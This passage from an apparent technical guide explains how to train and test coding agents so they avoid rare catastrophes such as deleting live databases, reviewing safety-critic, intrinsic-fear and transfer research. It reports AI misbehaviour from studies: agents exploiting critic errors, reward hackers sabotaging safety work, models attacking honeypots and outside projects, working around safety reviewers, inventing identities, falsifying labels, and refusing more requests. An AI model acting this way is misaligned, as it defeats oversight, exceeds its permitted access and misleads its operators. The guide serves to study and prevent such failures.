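| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 40 | less than 0.000001 | 0.015 | 0.67 |

A coding agent that takes 60 turns therefore needs a γ close to 1, or the warning fades before it reaches the early decisions.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains such a critic on recorded steps. The target for each step is the right-hand side of the recursion, computed with the critic's own prediction for the next step, and training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between its prediction and the target. At first, only the command that dropped the tables has a high target. Once the critic has learned that, the step before it gets a high target too, and so on back through the rollout. The critic also learns to predict more danger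 at similar states in other rollouts, including those that ended safely.

### From predicted risk to a penalty

Take a task where the agent searches for the live password in one rollout in ten and always finds it, then deletes the data 20% of the time. It never deletes anything without the password. With γ close to 1, the average risk before the search is 0.02, searching has a risk of 0.2 and not searching has a risk of 0. If L is the penalty for a deletion, the developer can penalize each step by

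L × (risk of the chosen action − average risk in that state)

Searching then gets a penalty of 0.18L, and not searching gets a reward of 0.02L. Penalizing only the deletion produces an update in 15% of groups of eight. The critic's penalty produces one in the 57% of groups that contain both choices.

The critic still has to learn the 20% from real deletions, but it can use every deletion recorded so far, whereas a policy update relies on the rollouts of one training step.

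The penalty uses the difference from the average risk because penalizing the risk itself at every step would count one catastrophe many times. For example, with γ at 0.9, the risks at the last six steps before a deletion that is sure to happen add up to 4.7, even though only one deletion happens.

Under GRPO, the developer should also add these penalties after normalizing the task reward. Otherwise, if all eight rollouts pass their tests and small errors in the critic give four of them a risk of 0.001 and the other four 0.002, dividing by the standard deviation turns that meaningless difference into advantages of +1 and −1.

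### Forgotten catastrophes and intrinsic fear

An early reason for training a danger model was that agents repeat mistakes they had learned to avoid. Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains almost no examples of it. As the network trains on this experience, its predictions for the dangerous states can drift uncorrected, and eventually the agent enters those states again.

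They demonstrated this with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which predict the future reward of each action and usually take the action with the highest prediction. In the game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more for standing higher but dies after going over the edge. The correct strategy is to climb when below a certain point and go down when above it. The DQN found this strategy quickly, but with further training it kept switching between it and always climbing. Its death rate settled at a constant level.

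A coding agent trained with GRPO has a similar weakness. Once it stops deleting data, its sampled groups no longer include deletions to compare with safer actions, so training stops reinforcing the lesson. Saunders and colleagues also blamed forgetting for their Pong agent's unstable risk. A separate test is needed to find out whether a large language model forgets as easily.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, has four steps:

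1. When a catastrophe happens, put the last k states before it on a danger list and the earlier states of that episode on a safe list.
2. Train a classifier d on batches drawn half from each list, so that d(s) estimates how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps.
3. Subtract λ × d(s′) from the DQN's training target, where λ sets the strength of the fear.
4. Raise λ gradually from zero early in training.

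The danger list keeps old catastrophes in the classifier's training data after the agent has stopped causing new ones. In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes.

The second test was Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a small k, some agents with intrinsic fear ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the classifier signalled danger for exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent earlier. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised k to 20. But early episodes were shorter than 20 steps, so every state in them counted as dangerous, and the researchers had to phase in the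 fear over a million steps.

A later version of the paper added three Atari games in which losing a life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three. In Freeway, the ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed, while the one with intrinsic fear learned to play. But in Seaquest, both agents died at about the same rate, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have sacrificed lives to score more points. So higher reward doesn't show that a fear penalty has made an agent safer.

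They also tried a simpler remedy on the two small problems, training the DQN more often on its stored catastrophes. This did not improve on the ordinary DQN, so extra training on the failures was not enough without a warning about the states that lead to them.

### Pretraining a critic to screen actions

Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic to block actions as well as to train the policy. In the first phase, the agent practises an easier task where failures are acceptable, and the critic learns from them. In the second, the agent learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. The software samples several actions, discards any whose predicted risk is above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The policy's training objective also includes a penalty for predicted risk.

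A critic trained on all past experience can be too pessimistic. If early, reckless versions of the agent often failed soon after a careful step, the data make that step look dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by training the critic mainly on recent rollouts in which it was already screening the actions. During pretraining, they also favour actions with a risk just below ε, because these actions give the most information about where the boundary lies.

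Tests of the method used three simulated tasks. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell in about 1% of the time during learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and about three times as often without the critic. With the critic, a robotic hand dropped a cube less often than with any other method tested, but an agent without a critic became better at rotating the cube. The threshold also changed behaviour as intended. The first agent walked around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2.

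The paper proves that the screened policy stays below the threshold if the critic is accurate, its training data cover every state and action it will meet, and a safe action always exists. The proof also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above ε, which isn't true of rare catastrophes. In most experiments ε was 0.1, so the filter would always allow a shortcut that destroys data once in 1,000 uses.

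The default discount of 0.7 weakens the filter further. In their version, a failure state seven steps ahead contributes 0.7^7, or about 0.08, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 misses even a certain failure at that distance.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the critic's errors by making it overestimate risk. The method adds a term to the critic's training that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so the critic predicts more risk for actions unlike any in the data. The software samples up to 100 actions and takes one with low enough predicted risk. The policy maximizes its task reward minus a multiple of predicted risk, and the multiple adjusts during training to keep failures below a target.

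In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling, this method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. A stricter χ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ at zero, the agents failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate at the start. Across the various targets tested, average failures fell below the target after about 500 episodes.

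The paper also bounds the probability of failure after each policy update:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × c / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is how much the critic overestimates risk, δ limits the size of the policy update, and c is the largest average change in risk that the update causes in any state. The bound is weak for long tasks. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and c at 0.001, the last term is 1.4, but a probability can't exceed 1. Cancelling that term would require a Δ of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the example agent's q of 1%.

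### Handing control to a second policy

In the previous two methods, one policy has to both pursue the task and avoid danger. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits these jobs between two policies. A task policy maximizes reward and ignores safety. If the critic estimates that the task policy's proposed action has a risk above ε, a recovery policy trained only to minimize risk acts instead. For the coding agent, the recovery policy might disconnect from the live database or ask the user what to do.

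Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately collect failures before the task policy starts learning. In navigation tasks, they place the agent in various positions and steer it towards the nearest obstacle. In tasks with blocks, they guide the robot's arm towards the target and add random movements once it is close enough to topple something. The critic and the recovery policy train on these data first, then continue learning from the agent's own experience.

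The Recovery RL paper scored each method by its ratio of successes to safety violations, after adding one to both counts. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was about three times that of the next best method, over three runs. The other methods that used a critic had the same critic, trained on the same failures, so Recovery RL's advantage over them came from how it used the critic.

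In one of the block tasks, leaving out pretraining made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining hurt them less. Pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as on 20,000, but fewer than 1,000 worked much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the warning had come either too late or to a policy that could not use it.

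When the recovery policy takes over, the software records the task policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. But a coding agent trained this way would learn that proposing to drop the tables leads to a safe handover. Unless the handover reduces its reward, its own q might not fall, and the developer would then have to release the critic and the recovery policy along with the agent.

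### Risk prediction for language-model agents

A language model can already answer many questions about danger correctly, but it may not apply this knowledge when acting. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that models passed over 98% of the tests of abstract risk knowledge, such as whether a command that erases the whole disk is dangerous. Their performance fell by more than 23% when they had to identify the same kinds of risk in an actual trajectory. When acting as agents, they passed fewer than 26% of the safety tests. More capable models and reasoning models showed the same pattern.

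The paper's remedy is a separate verifier that criticizes each proposed action. Another component first rewrites the trajectory as an abstract description, which makes the risk easier for a model to identify. A developer building a critic for the coding agent could similarly give the critic a summary such as "the agent is about to delete tables in a live database with no backup" along with the raw log.

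*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that predict an action's consequences before the agent carries it out. Across seven models and two safety environments, giving predictions a greater role did not steadily improve safety. It could also reduce task completion and greatly increase the computation required. Safety gains sometimes persisted when the researchers corrupted the predictions, and agents still committed violations after predictions that the researchers had verified as correct.

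The result with corrupted predictions suggests that some of the benefit may come from making the agent pause and reconsider. A developer can run a similar check in training by shuffling the critic's scores between states. If the agent improves just as much with shuffled scores, the improvement does not come from the critic's ability to identify dangerous states.

Both papers deal with checks on an agent's proposed actions. Loye and colleagues train the agent, but their criteria judge what it has already done. Using a critic's forecast as a training penalty would combine the two approaches. The four experiments with games and robots are only indirect evidence that this would work for language-model agents. A robot's state is a short list of measurements or an image, while a coding agent's includes a long conversation. Changing one word in a configuration file can also make a harmless command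 catastrophic.

### Collecting failures and correcting the scores

A critic can learn from deletions that the agent would never make. These examples need no importance weights, because the critic only has to learn what follows the command, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. So a developer can run the deletion in a sandbox and record the result with a risk of 1. The risk of earlier steps does depend on the agent, because the recursion uses the action the agent would take next.

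The developer can estimate those earlier values by restoring a snapshot and running the agent from it many times. If the agent deletes the data in 10 of 50 runs, the estimated risk is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The method works poorly for small risks. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 61% chance that the agent won't delete the data in any of the 50 runs.

Most recorded steps are safe, so a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate by never signalling danger. If every rollout in the running example has 60 turns, the run has about 30.7 million turns. The 51 deletions with five danger states each give only 255 dangerous ones, or about 1 in 120,000. Lipton and colleagues' half-and-half batches solve this imbalance, but they also inflate the scores. The correction is

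true odds = predicted odds × natural odds of danger / odds of danger in the training batches

With these numbers, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.08%. This inflation does less harm if the developer only needs scores that rise with danger, because λ can offset part of it, but it matters a great deal if the developer compares the score with a threshold such as 1%. The developer can oversample dangerous tasks without distorting the estimated risk of a given state and action, but selecting rollouts because they ended in a deletion distorts that estimate.

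The developer can check the corrected scores by running 1,000 continuations from fresh states with a predicted risk of about 2%. If the scores are accurate, about 20 of the continuations should end in a deletion.

### Choosing a threshold and updating the critic

The right threshold depends on the cost of an interruption. If stopping to ask the user costs c points of reward and a deletion costs L, stopping is worthwhile when the risk exceeds

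ε = c / L

With c at 0.2 and L at 100, the threshold is 0.002, which is 50 times stricter than Srinivasan and colleagues' usual setting. But a stricter threshold causes more false alarms, and these accumulate over a rollout. If the critic wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and the errors are independent, 45% of harmless 60-turn rollouts will have at least one false alarm.

The critic also needs updating as the agent changes. Srinivasan and colleagues trained the walking robot with and without updating the critic on new rollouts during pretraining. With the updates, the robot fell less often in pretraining and earned a much higher task reward in the second phase, because the critic was less pessimistic. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the performance lost to an imperfect danger model includes a term that grows with λ and with how much the states the agent visits change between updates.

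Updating the critic can bring the forgetting back, however, because the risk of a state depends on what the current agent does there. As the agent learns to leave live databases alone, an accurate critic lowers its risk estimate for finding the password, and the penalty for searching shrinks. A permanent danger list avoids this but keeps penalizing states that the agent now handles safely. The developer can instead keep a fixed set of old deletions in the critic's training data, with the final command labelled as risk 1, and update the risk of the earlier steps based on the current agent's behavior. The command then keeps its label even if the agent has not written it for thousands of rollouts.

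### Harmless states, blind spots and exploited errors

A critic trained on a few deletions may link the danger to the wrong details. If every recorded deletion followed a failed migration, the critic may assign high risk to all failed migrations, and the agent will learn to give up on them. The matched harmless tasks help prevent this because they include the same error message and the same command on a scratch database, with no catastrophe afterwards.

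Blind spots are harder to find. If the training data contain no catastrophes, every target in the recursion is zero, so the critic predicts no risk anywhere. The same happens for any kind of harm missing from the data. For example, a critic trained only on database deletions gets no training signal that uploading customer records is risky. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' overestimation helps somewhat by raising the predicted risk of unfamiliar actions, but the critic may not distinguish an upload to the wrong server from the thousands of safe uploads in its data.

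Training against a critic also rewards the agent for finding the critic's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent found one in its blocker. A coding agent might learn to put the deletion inside a script with an innocent name, if the critic gives that a low danger score and the tests then pass.

Screening many actions has a similar effect even if the agent doesn't learn. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a true risk of 5%, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 predicted risks will be about zero on average, so a system that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk would treat a 5% risk as no risk.

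The developer should therefore keep the direct penalty for real deletions, which the critic's errors cannot cancel, and add the agent's new failures to the critic's training data. A second critic, trained on different failures and never used in the reward, can give an early sign of exploitation. If the first critic's predicted risk falls during training while the second's stays the same, the agent may be learning to lower the first critic's prediction without becoming safer. The developer can then restore the states where the two critics disagree most, run the agent from them, and count how often it deletes the data.

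## Test whether the agent avoids catastrophes it was not trained on

Suppose training has lowered the example agent's rate of deleting data on dangerous tasks from 1% to 0.1%. The agent may have learned to check what it is about to destroy, or only to leave databases alone when a migration fails. Either lesson would give the same result on tasks like those in training, but customers will bring situations that nobody wrote a task for. The developer has to test the agent on dangers that training left out to find out which lesson it learned.

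### Four distances from training

A new danger can differ from the training tasks in its details, in what triggers the harm, in the harm itself, or in the tools and setting.

| Distance | Example for the coding agent | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | The same kind of failing migration in another project, with different database software | Whole projects and task templates |
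| New triggers | The disk is full, and deleting the only copy of the data would free space | Every task with a full disk, including the harmless ones |
| New harms | The agent could upload customer records to an outside server | Every task, penalty and safety-critic example that involves such uploads |
| New tools or settings | The agent works as an office assistant and could permanently erase a shared mailbox | Every task that uses those tools |

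The pattern of results shows what to fix. If deletions become rarer on new migrations but not when the disk is full, the agent has probably learned to associate the danger only with failed migrations, and the developer should add tasks with other triggers. If the agent avoids deleting data but still uploads it to strangers, the training set needs more kinds of harm. The mailbox example changes only the tools and keeps the same harm (permanent deletion), so the developer could attribute a failure there to the new tools.

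Every distance also needs matched harmless tasks, to catch an agent that refuses all unfamiliar work.

### Keep the test separate

The developer should assign each recorded failure to training or testing before writing variants of it, so that all its variants end up in the same set. If the developer writes 100 variants of one failure and moves 20 of them at random into the test, those 20 share their trigger, and often their wording, with the 80 used for training. The test then shows, at most, whether the agent avoids new instances of a failure it was trained on.

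Information about a held-out danger can also leak into training through prefilled plans, a judge model's instructions or the safety critic's danger list. A critic trained on uploads would penalize them even if the developer had removed every upload task. The developer can no longer change the text used to pretrain the language model, which almost certainly included material about data leaks, so a "new" harm is new only to the safety training.

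Writing the test after training prevents the agent from being trained on it directly, but the people who write it still know which failures they have just fixed. If the developer also uses the held-out tasks to choose between versions of the agent, it should keep a final set of tasks unused until it has chosen.

For new triggers, the sample size that matters is the number of triggers, however many rollouts the developer runs on each. If the agent behaves safely on all of k held-out triggers, we can say with 95% confidence that the share of triggers on which it would fail is below

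1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This bound is 39% for six triggers and 14% for 20. Both figures assume that the developer drew the triggers at random from all those that customers will bring, which nobody can guarantee. A developer with only six triggers can learn more from them by training six versions of the agent in shorter runs, leaving a different trigger out of each, and testing each version on the trigger left out of its training.

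### Choose a baseline

The agent might never have uploaded anything even without the deletion training, so a low failure rate on uploads does not show that the training helped. The developer needs a comparison agent that starts from the same checkpoint and trains for the same number of steps, with ordinary tasks in place of the dangerous ones. The starting checkpoint is a poor substitute, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also change q. It is also useful to train another agent on the dangerous tasks without the penalty, to test whether the penalty made the difference or just the practice with databases.

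Training an agent directly on the held-out danger shows how much improvement was possible. The developer can then calculate

transfer = (q of baseline − q after deletion training) / (q of baseline − q after direct training)

If the baseline agent uploads records in 10% of the test rollouts, the agent trained against deletion does so in 7%, and the agent trained against uploads does so in 0.5%, then the two kinds of training reduce uploads by 3 and 9.5 percentage points. The transfer is 3/9.5, or about a third. If the baseline rate is zero, the test can't measure transfer, and the tasks need to tempt the agent more strongly.

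Weak transfer takes many rollouts to detect. If two agents take catastrophic actions in 10% and 7% of rollouts, each agent needs about 700 rollouts before the difference is twice its standard error. With rates of 10% and 9%, each needs about 6,900.

### Unseen versions of a familiar danger

An agent can fail even when its test environments differ only slightly from its training environments. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one lava cell. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava. The test grids differed from the training grids only in their starting layout. In the harder version, the agent saw only the nearby cells and had to explore to find the goal.

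Kenton and colleagues trained an ordinary deep Q-network on 1,000 grids until it stopped improving on them, but it still walked into the lava in some unseen grids. They cite earlier work in which agents generalized perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000.

Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained networks reduced the catastrophes significantly, even with very few training grids. So did adding a classifier that blocked moves it classified as catastrophic. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the ordinary agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

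The same ideas did not help much in CoinRun, a game where the agent must jump over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices led to catastrophe about as often as using one agent. They suspect this is because the fall comes several steps after the jump, when the agent can no longer avoid it. Disagreement between the five agents' predictions helped predict a fall one step ahead, but it was less useful ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. A coding agent that deletes an old backup on turn 10 and overwrites the last copy of the data on turn 40 would pose the same difficulty.

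These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks started with no knowledge of lava, whereas a language model already knows that dropping a database table destroys data. A language model may need far fewer than 1,000 examples to avoid deletions in a new project, but we can't work out how many from the grid experiments.

### Why a penalized action can persist

Training on one situation can make a bad action more likely in another that resembles it. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why agents keep repeating useless actions after GRPO training. In the paper's formula, a flawed action's average advantage is negative, like the average update derived earlier, so training should make the action rarer.

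But an agent's input changes little from one turn to the next, and the agent chooses from a limited set of actions. An update that rewards an action in one context therefore also raises its probability in similar contexts, an effect the paper calls gradient coupling. To show this, the researchers trained a model for one step on a single recorded action in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and measured how the probabilities of other recorded actions changed. The effect was strongest when the trained action appeared again with a different input.

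Liu and colleagues represent the upward push from similar good examples as a constant, c. The flawed action becomes more likely whenever

c > q × r × (1 − q)

Here q is the action's probability and r is how much it raises the risk of failure. The right-hand side is the average strength of the penalty, ignoring the division by the standard deviation. It is largest when q is 50%. Above that, the penalty weakens as the action becomes more common, so the agent can take a harmful action more and more often. The paper calls the range below 50% safe because any increase in q there strengthens the penalty.

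That range is not safe enough for catastrophic actions. If r is 1 and c is 0.001, the push and the penalty balance when q is about 0.1%. On this model, training would lower the example agent's deletion rate from 1% to 0.1% and no further. The push could come from the matched harmless tasks, which reward the agent for dropping the tables of a scratch database. It should fade as the agent masters those tasks, because a nearly certain success has an advantage close to zero. Until then, the agent needs to be able to tell the two kinds of task apart when it decides what to do, for example because it has just printed the name and contents of the database.

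Liu and colleagues also trained the model to classify actions as good or bad, to try to separate the two inside the model. Their full method adds instructions based on the model's common mistakes to its prompt. They tested it on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using tasks at three levels of difference from the training tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

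| Test and model | Training | Familiar tasks | New tasks of a familiar kind | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | GRPO | 86.7 | 85.9 | 69.7 |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | With classification | 89.8 | 88.2 | 81.5 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | GRPO | 92.3 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | With classification | 93.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| ScienceWorld, 1.5B | GRPO | 59.4 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| ScienceWorld, 1.5B | With classification | 62.7 | 54.6 | 46.1 |
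| ScienceWorld, 7B | GRPO | 72.4 | 59.3 | 41.4 |
| ScienceWorld, 7B | With classification | 77.3 | 67.0 | 46.1 |

In three of the four comparisons, the method helped most on new kinds of task. A developer who tested only familiar tasks would have seen gains of 1 to 5 points and missed a gain of almost 12 points. The errors in these experiments wasted time but harmed nobody, so it is unclear whether the method also reduces rare deletions.

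### Training on conversations

The best evidence for transfer to new harms comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. The conversations cover 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each comes with criteria for grading the answer. In one, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter before a visit. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet or limits the update to a small group, with a way to undo it.

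These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. The researchers compared the two models on 53 evaluations covering deception, cheating on tasks, harmful agent behaviour and health advice. The evaluations were built separately from the conversations, though members of the same team built some of them. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

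Some evaluations resemble the training conversations, so the researchers also trained a model only on health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On a test of whether models cheat on impossible coding problems, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still gave better answers on health evaluations.

In the penalty-free comparison, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did with the trait reward. So the improvement came from rewarding the traits, not just from seeing the situations.

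The trained model also refused more requests than the baseline, 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% on everyday requests. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases in which neither model refused. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure.

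For a coding agent, the main limitation is that the training data were conversations. The model did improve on a test of deceptive tool use without any training on these traits during tool use, but its refusals on that test rose by 16 points, which makes the result harder to interpret. The evaluations also measure failures common enough to show up in an average score, unlike a deletion that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

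Bad behavior learned in training can also spread to other situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. A faulty deletion check could therefore do more damage than a few missed deletions, so the developer should also test for harms unrelated to databases.

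### Safe in chat but unsafe with tools

Safety training for chatbots mostly teaches them to refuse harmful requests, but an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies this with ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user says the disk is almost full and asks the agent to delete files to free as much space as possible. In another, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication dose without saying by how much.

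A second model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did poorly on safety, with scores between 1.23 and 1.80 from one of the two evaluators. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, made up a new dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record. Some of OpenAI's models did better, with GPT-5 scoring 2.62.

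Plaut takes the low scores as a sign that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex work with tools. Four of the models had certainly received such training, but the experiment didn't test versions of them without it, so we can't tell whether the training transferred a little or not at all. Either way, a good record of refusing harmful chat requests is weak evidence that an agent will leave a live database alone. Tests of language-model agents should therefore include tool use, even if the developer considers the harm familiar.

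### Whether the lesson survives later training

Developers often continue to train a model after its safety training, and the new training could undo the old. Plaut tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Because the originals behaved unsafely, Plaut first trained them for safety with DPO, then used the same method to train them for helpfulness. The preference pairs came from attempts by 27 models. For each of three random seeds, Plaut trained the models on data from 72 tasks and tested them on the other 72. The test and the training data were always graded by different evaluators.

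The share of the safety gain that survived is

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training, at both settings of DPO's β. Individual results ranged from 64% to 105%, where a figure above 100% means that helpfulness training slightly raised the safety score. When the order was reversed, only 11% or 4% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training, depending on β.

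A 16% loss would still matter for deletions. Suppose safety training lowers q from 1% to 0.1%, and later training undoes 16% of that drop. That would raise q to 0.24%, more than double what the developer measured after safety training.

The safety that survives later training may also be mostly caution. Across all of Plaut's training runs, models that became safer became less helpful, and one change accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. No model learned to be both safe and helpful, even when training rewarded both and the data included examples from models that were both. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. The study used a single benchmark and a parameter-efficient form of DPO, so a long GRPO run on coding tasks could erode more of the safety training. The developer can check this by repeating the four-distance test after every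 later stage of training.

### The GPT-6 Astra tests

OpenAI designed several tests to check whether GPT-6 Astra's alignment training carried over to unfamiliar situations. The best known is a honeypot, a planted target that a well-behaved agent should leave alone. It followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

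The honeypot test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. As the honeypot, OpenAI placed a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

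OpenAI says it did not build honeypot training environments specifically to target this test or reproduce the incident, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they came up in other tasks. If those tasks contained no similar honeypots, the test measures whether penalizing a kind of misconduct in training also prevents it when the trigger is new. The table compares this test's result with others in the system card. All figures are failure rates.

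| Test | Relation to training | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot | Training did not specifically target it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | Built after training | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | Built after training | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | Not stated | 52% | 0% |
| Causes unintended outcomes in office work, without a confirmation policy | Training taught care with consequential actions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
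| The same, with the policy | Training taught the model to follow the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The failures closest to the Hugging Face incident disappeared, while those in realistic work only became less common. With the confirmation policy, unintended outcomes in office work fell by a factor of 2.7, and serious misconduct in the simulated Codex tasks fell by about half. A sceptic can point out that developers would see this pattern if they had fixed the failures they knew about and left the underlying tendency mostly intact.

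Other results fit that explanation less well. Without the policy, the improvement in office work was more than fivefold. Apollo Research also gave both models a simulated research task very different from hacking. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, compared with 17 of 10,000 for Astra. The size of each drop also depends on how hard the test was for Sol, and OpenAI chose the honeypot problems to be as difficult as possible.

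The comparison can't settle the argument, because Sol is not a matched baseline. OpenAI made changes throughout Astra's training, including to the mix of pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning, and Astra is also more capable. To know what the penalties for unauthorized actions achieved, we would need to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

Astra never attacked the honeypot, but OpenAI acknowledges that this does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real use. The test covers only two planted services during unusually hard exercises. Astra often reasoned about how the task was set up, especially whether it was impossible on purpose, so recognizing the test may have affected the result.

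An outside test in the same field had a much worse result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project that was not part of the exercise, and in some runs it invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs. AISI reported in a September 2026 post that Astra makes such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

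Astra often considered whether these exercises were simulated, which may have affected its behaviour. Still, the failure rate was 0% in one test and 12% in the other, even though both involve a frustrated agent and a tempting target outside its assignment. A single held-out test would have missed this difference. The equivalent for the coding agent would be destroying no databases when migrations fail, but destroying one in about every eight tasks when the disk is full.

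The effect of the clearer instructions also suggests testing each danger with and without an explicit prohibition. An agent that leaves the database alone only when the prompt forbids deletion has learned to follow that instruction, and many users won't think to write it.

### Number, variety and explanation

When transfer is poor, the developer could write more tasks of the same kind, write new kinds, or explain to the model why the action is wrong. The published experiments give some support for each option, but none compares all three.

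Kenton and colleagues varied only the number of training examples, and an agent that had seen 1,000 versions of one danger could still fail on a new version. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model only on health conversations, and its behaviour improved in other fields too, although the conversations covered varied situations and the training rewarded broad traits. But when Sha and colleagues used a narrower training set, containing only dangerous user prompts, the model became far more vulnerable to malicious tool output.

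The main evidence for explanation is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, it found that training on documents that explain the reasons for good agent behaviour improved results on held-out alignment tests more than training on demonstrations alone, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Apollo's experiment with Astra also supports explanation, though it put the explanation in the prompt and involved no training. When the prompt explained how inaccurate labels would cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have falsified labels about 34 times.

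The developer can measure the three effects separately by training four versions of the coding agent for the same number of steps:

| Dangerous tasks | Triggers | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Failing migrations | Unrelated |
| 600 | Failing migrations | Unrelated |
| 600 | Six triggers, with 100 tasks each | Unrelated |
| 600 | Six triggers, with 100 tasks each | Why each deletion would be harmful |

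Going from 100 to 600 migration tasks shows the effect of the number of tasks, spreading the 600 over six triggers shows the effect of variety, and replacing the unrelated text with explanations shows the effect of explanation. The unrelated text should be as long as the explanations, so that the amount of extra training is equal. All four versions then take the same test, which uses triggers, harms and tools absent from their training. The test also includes harmless tasks, to detect a version that has stopped doing tasks altogether.
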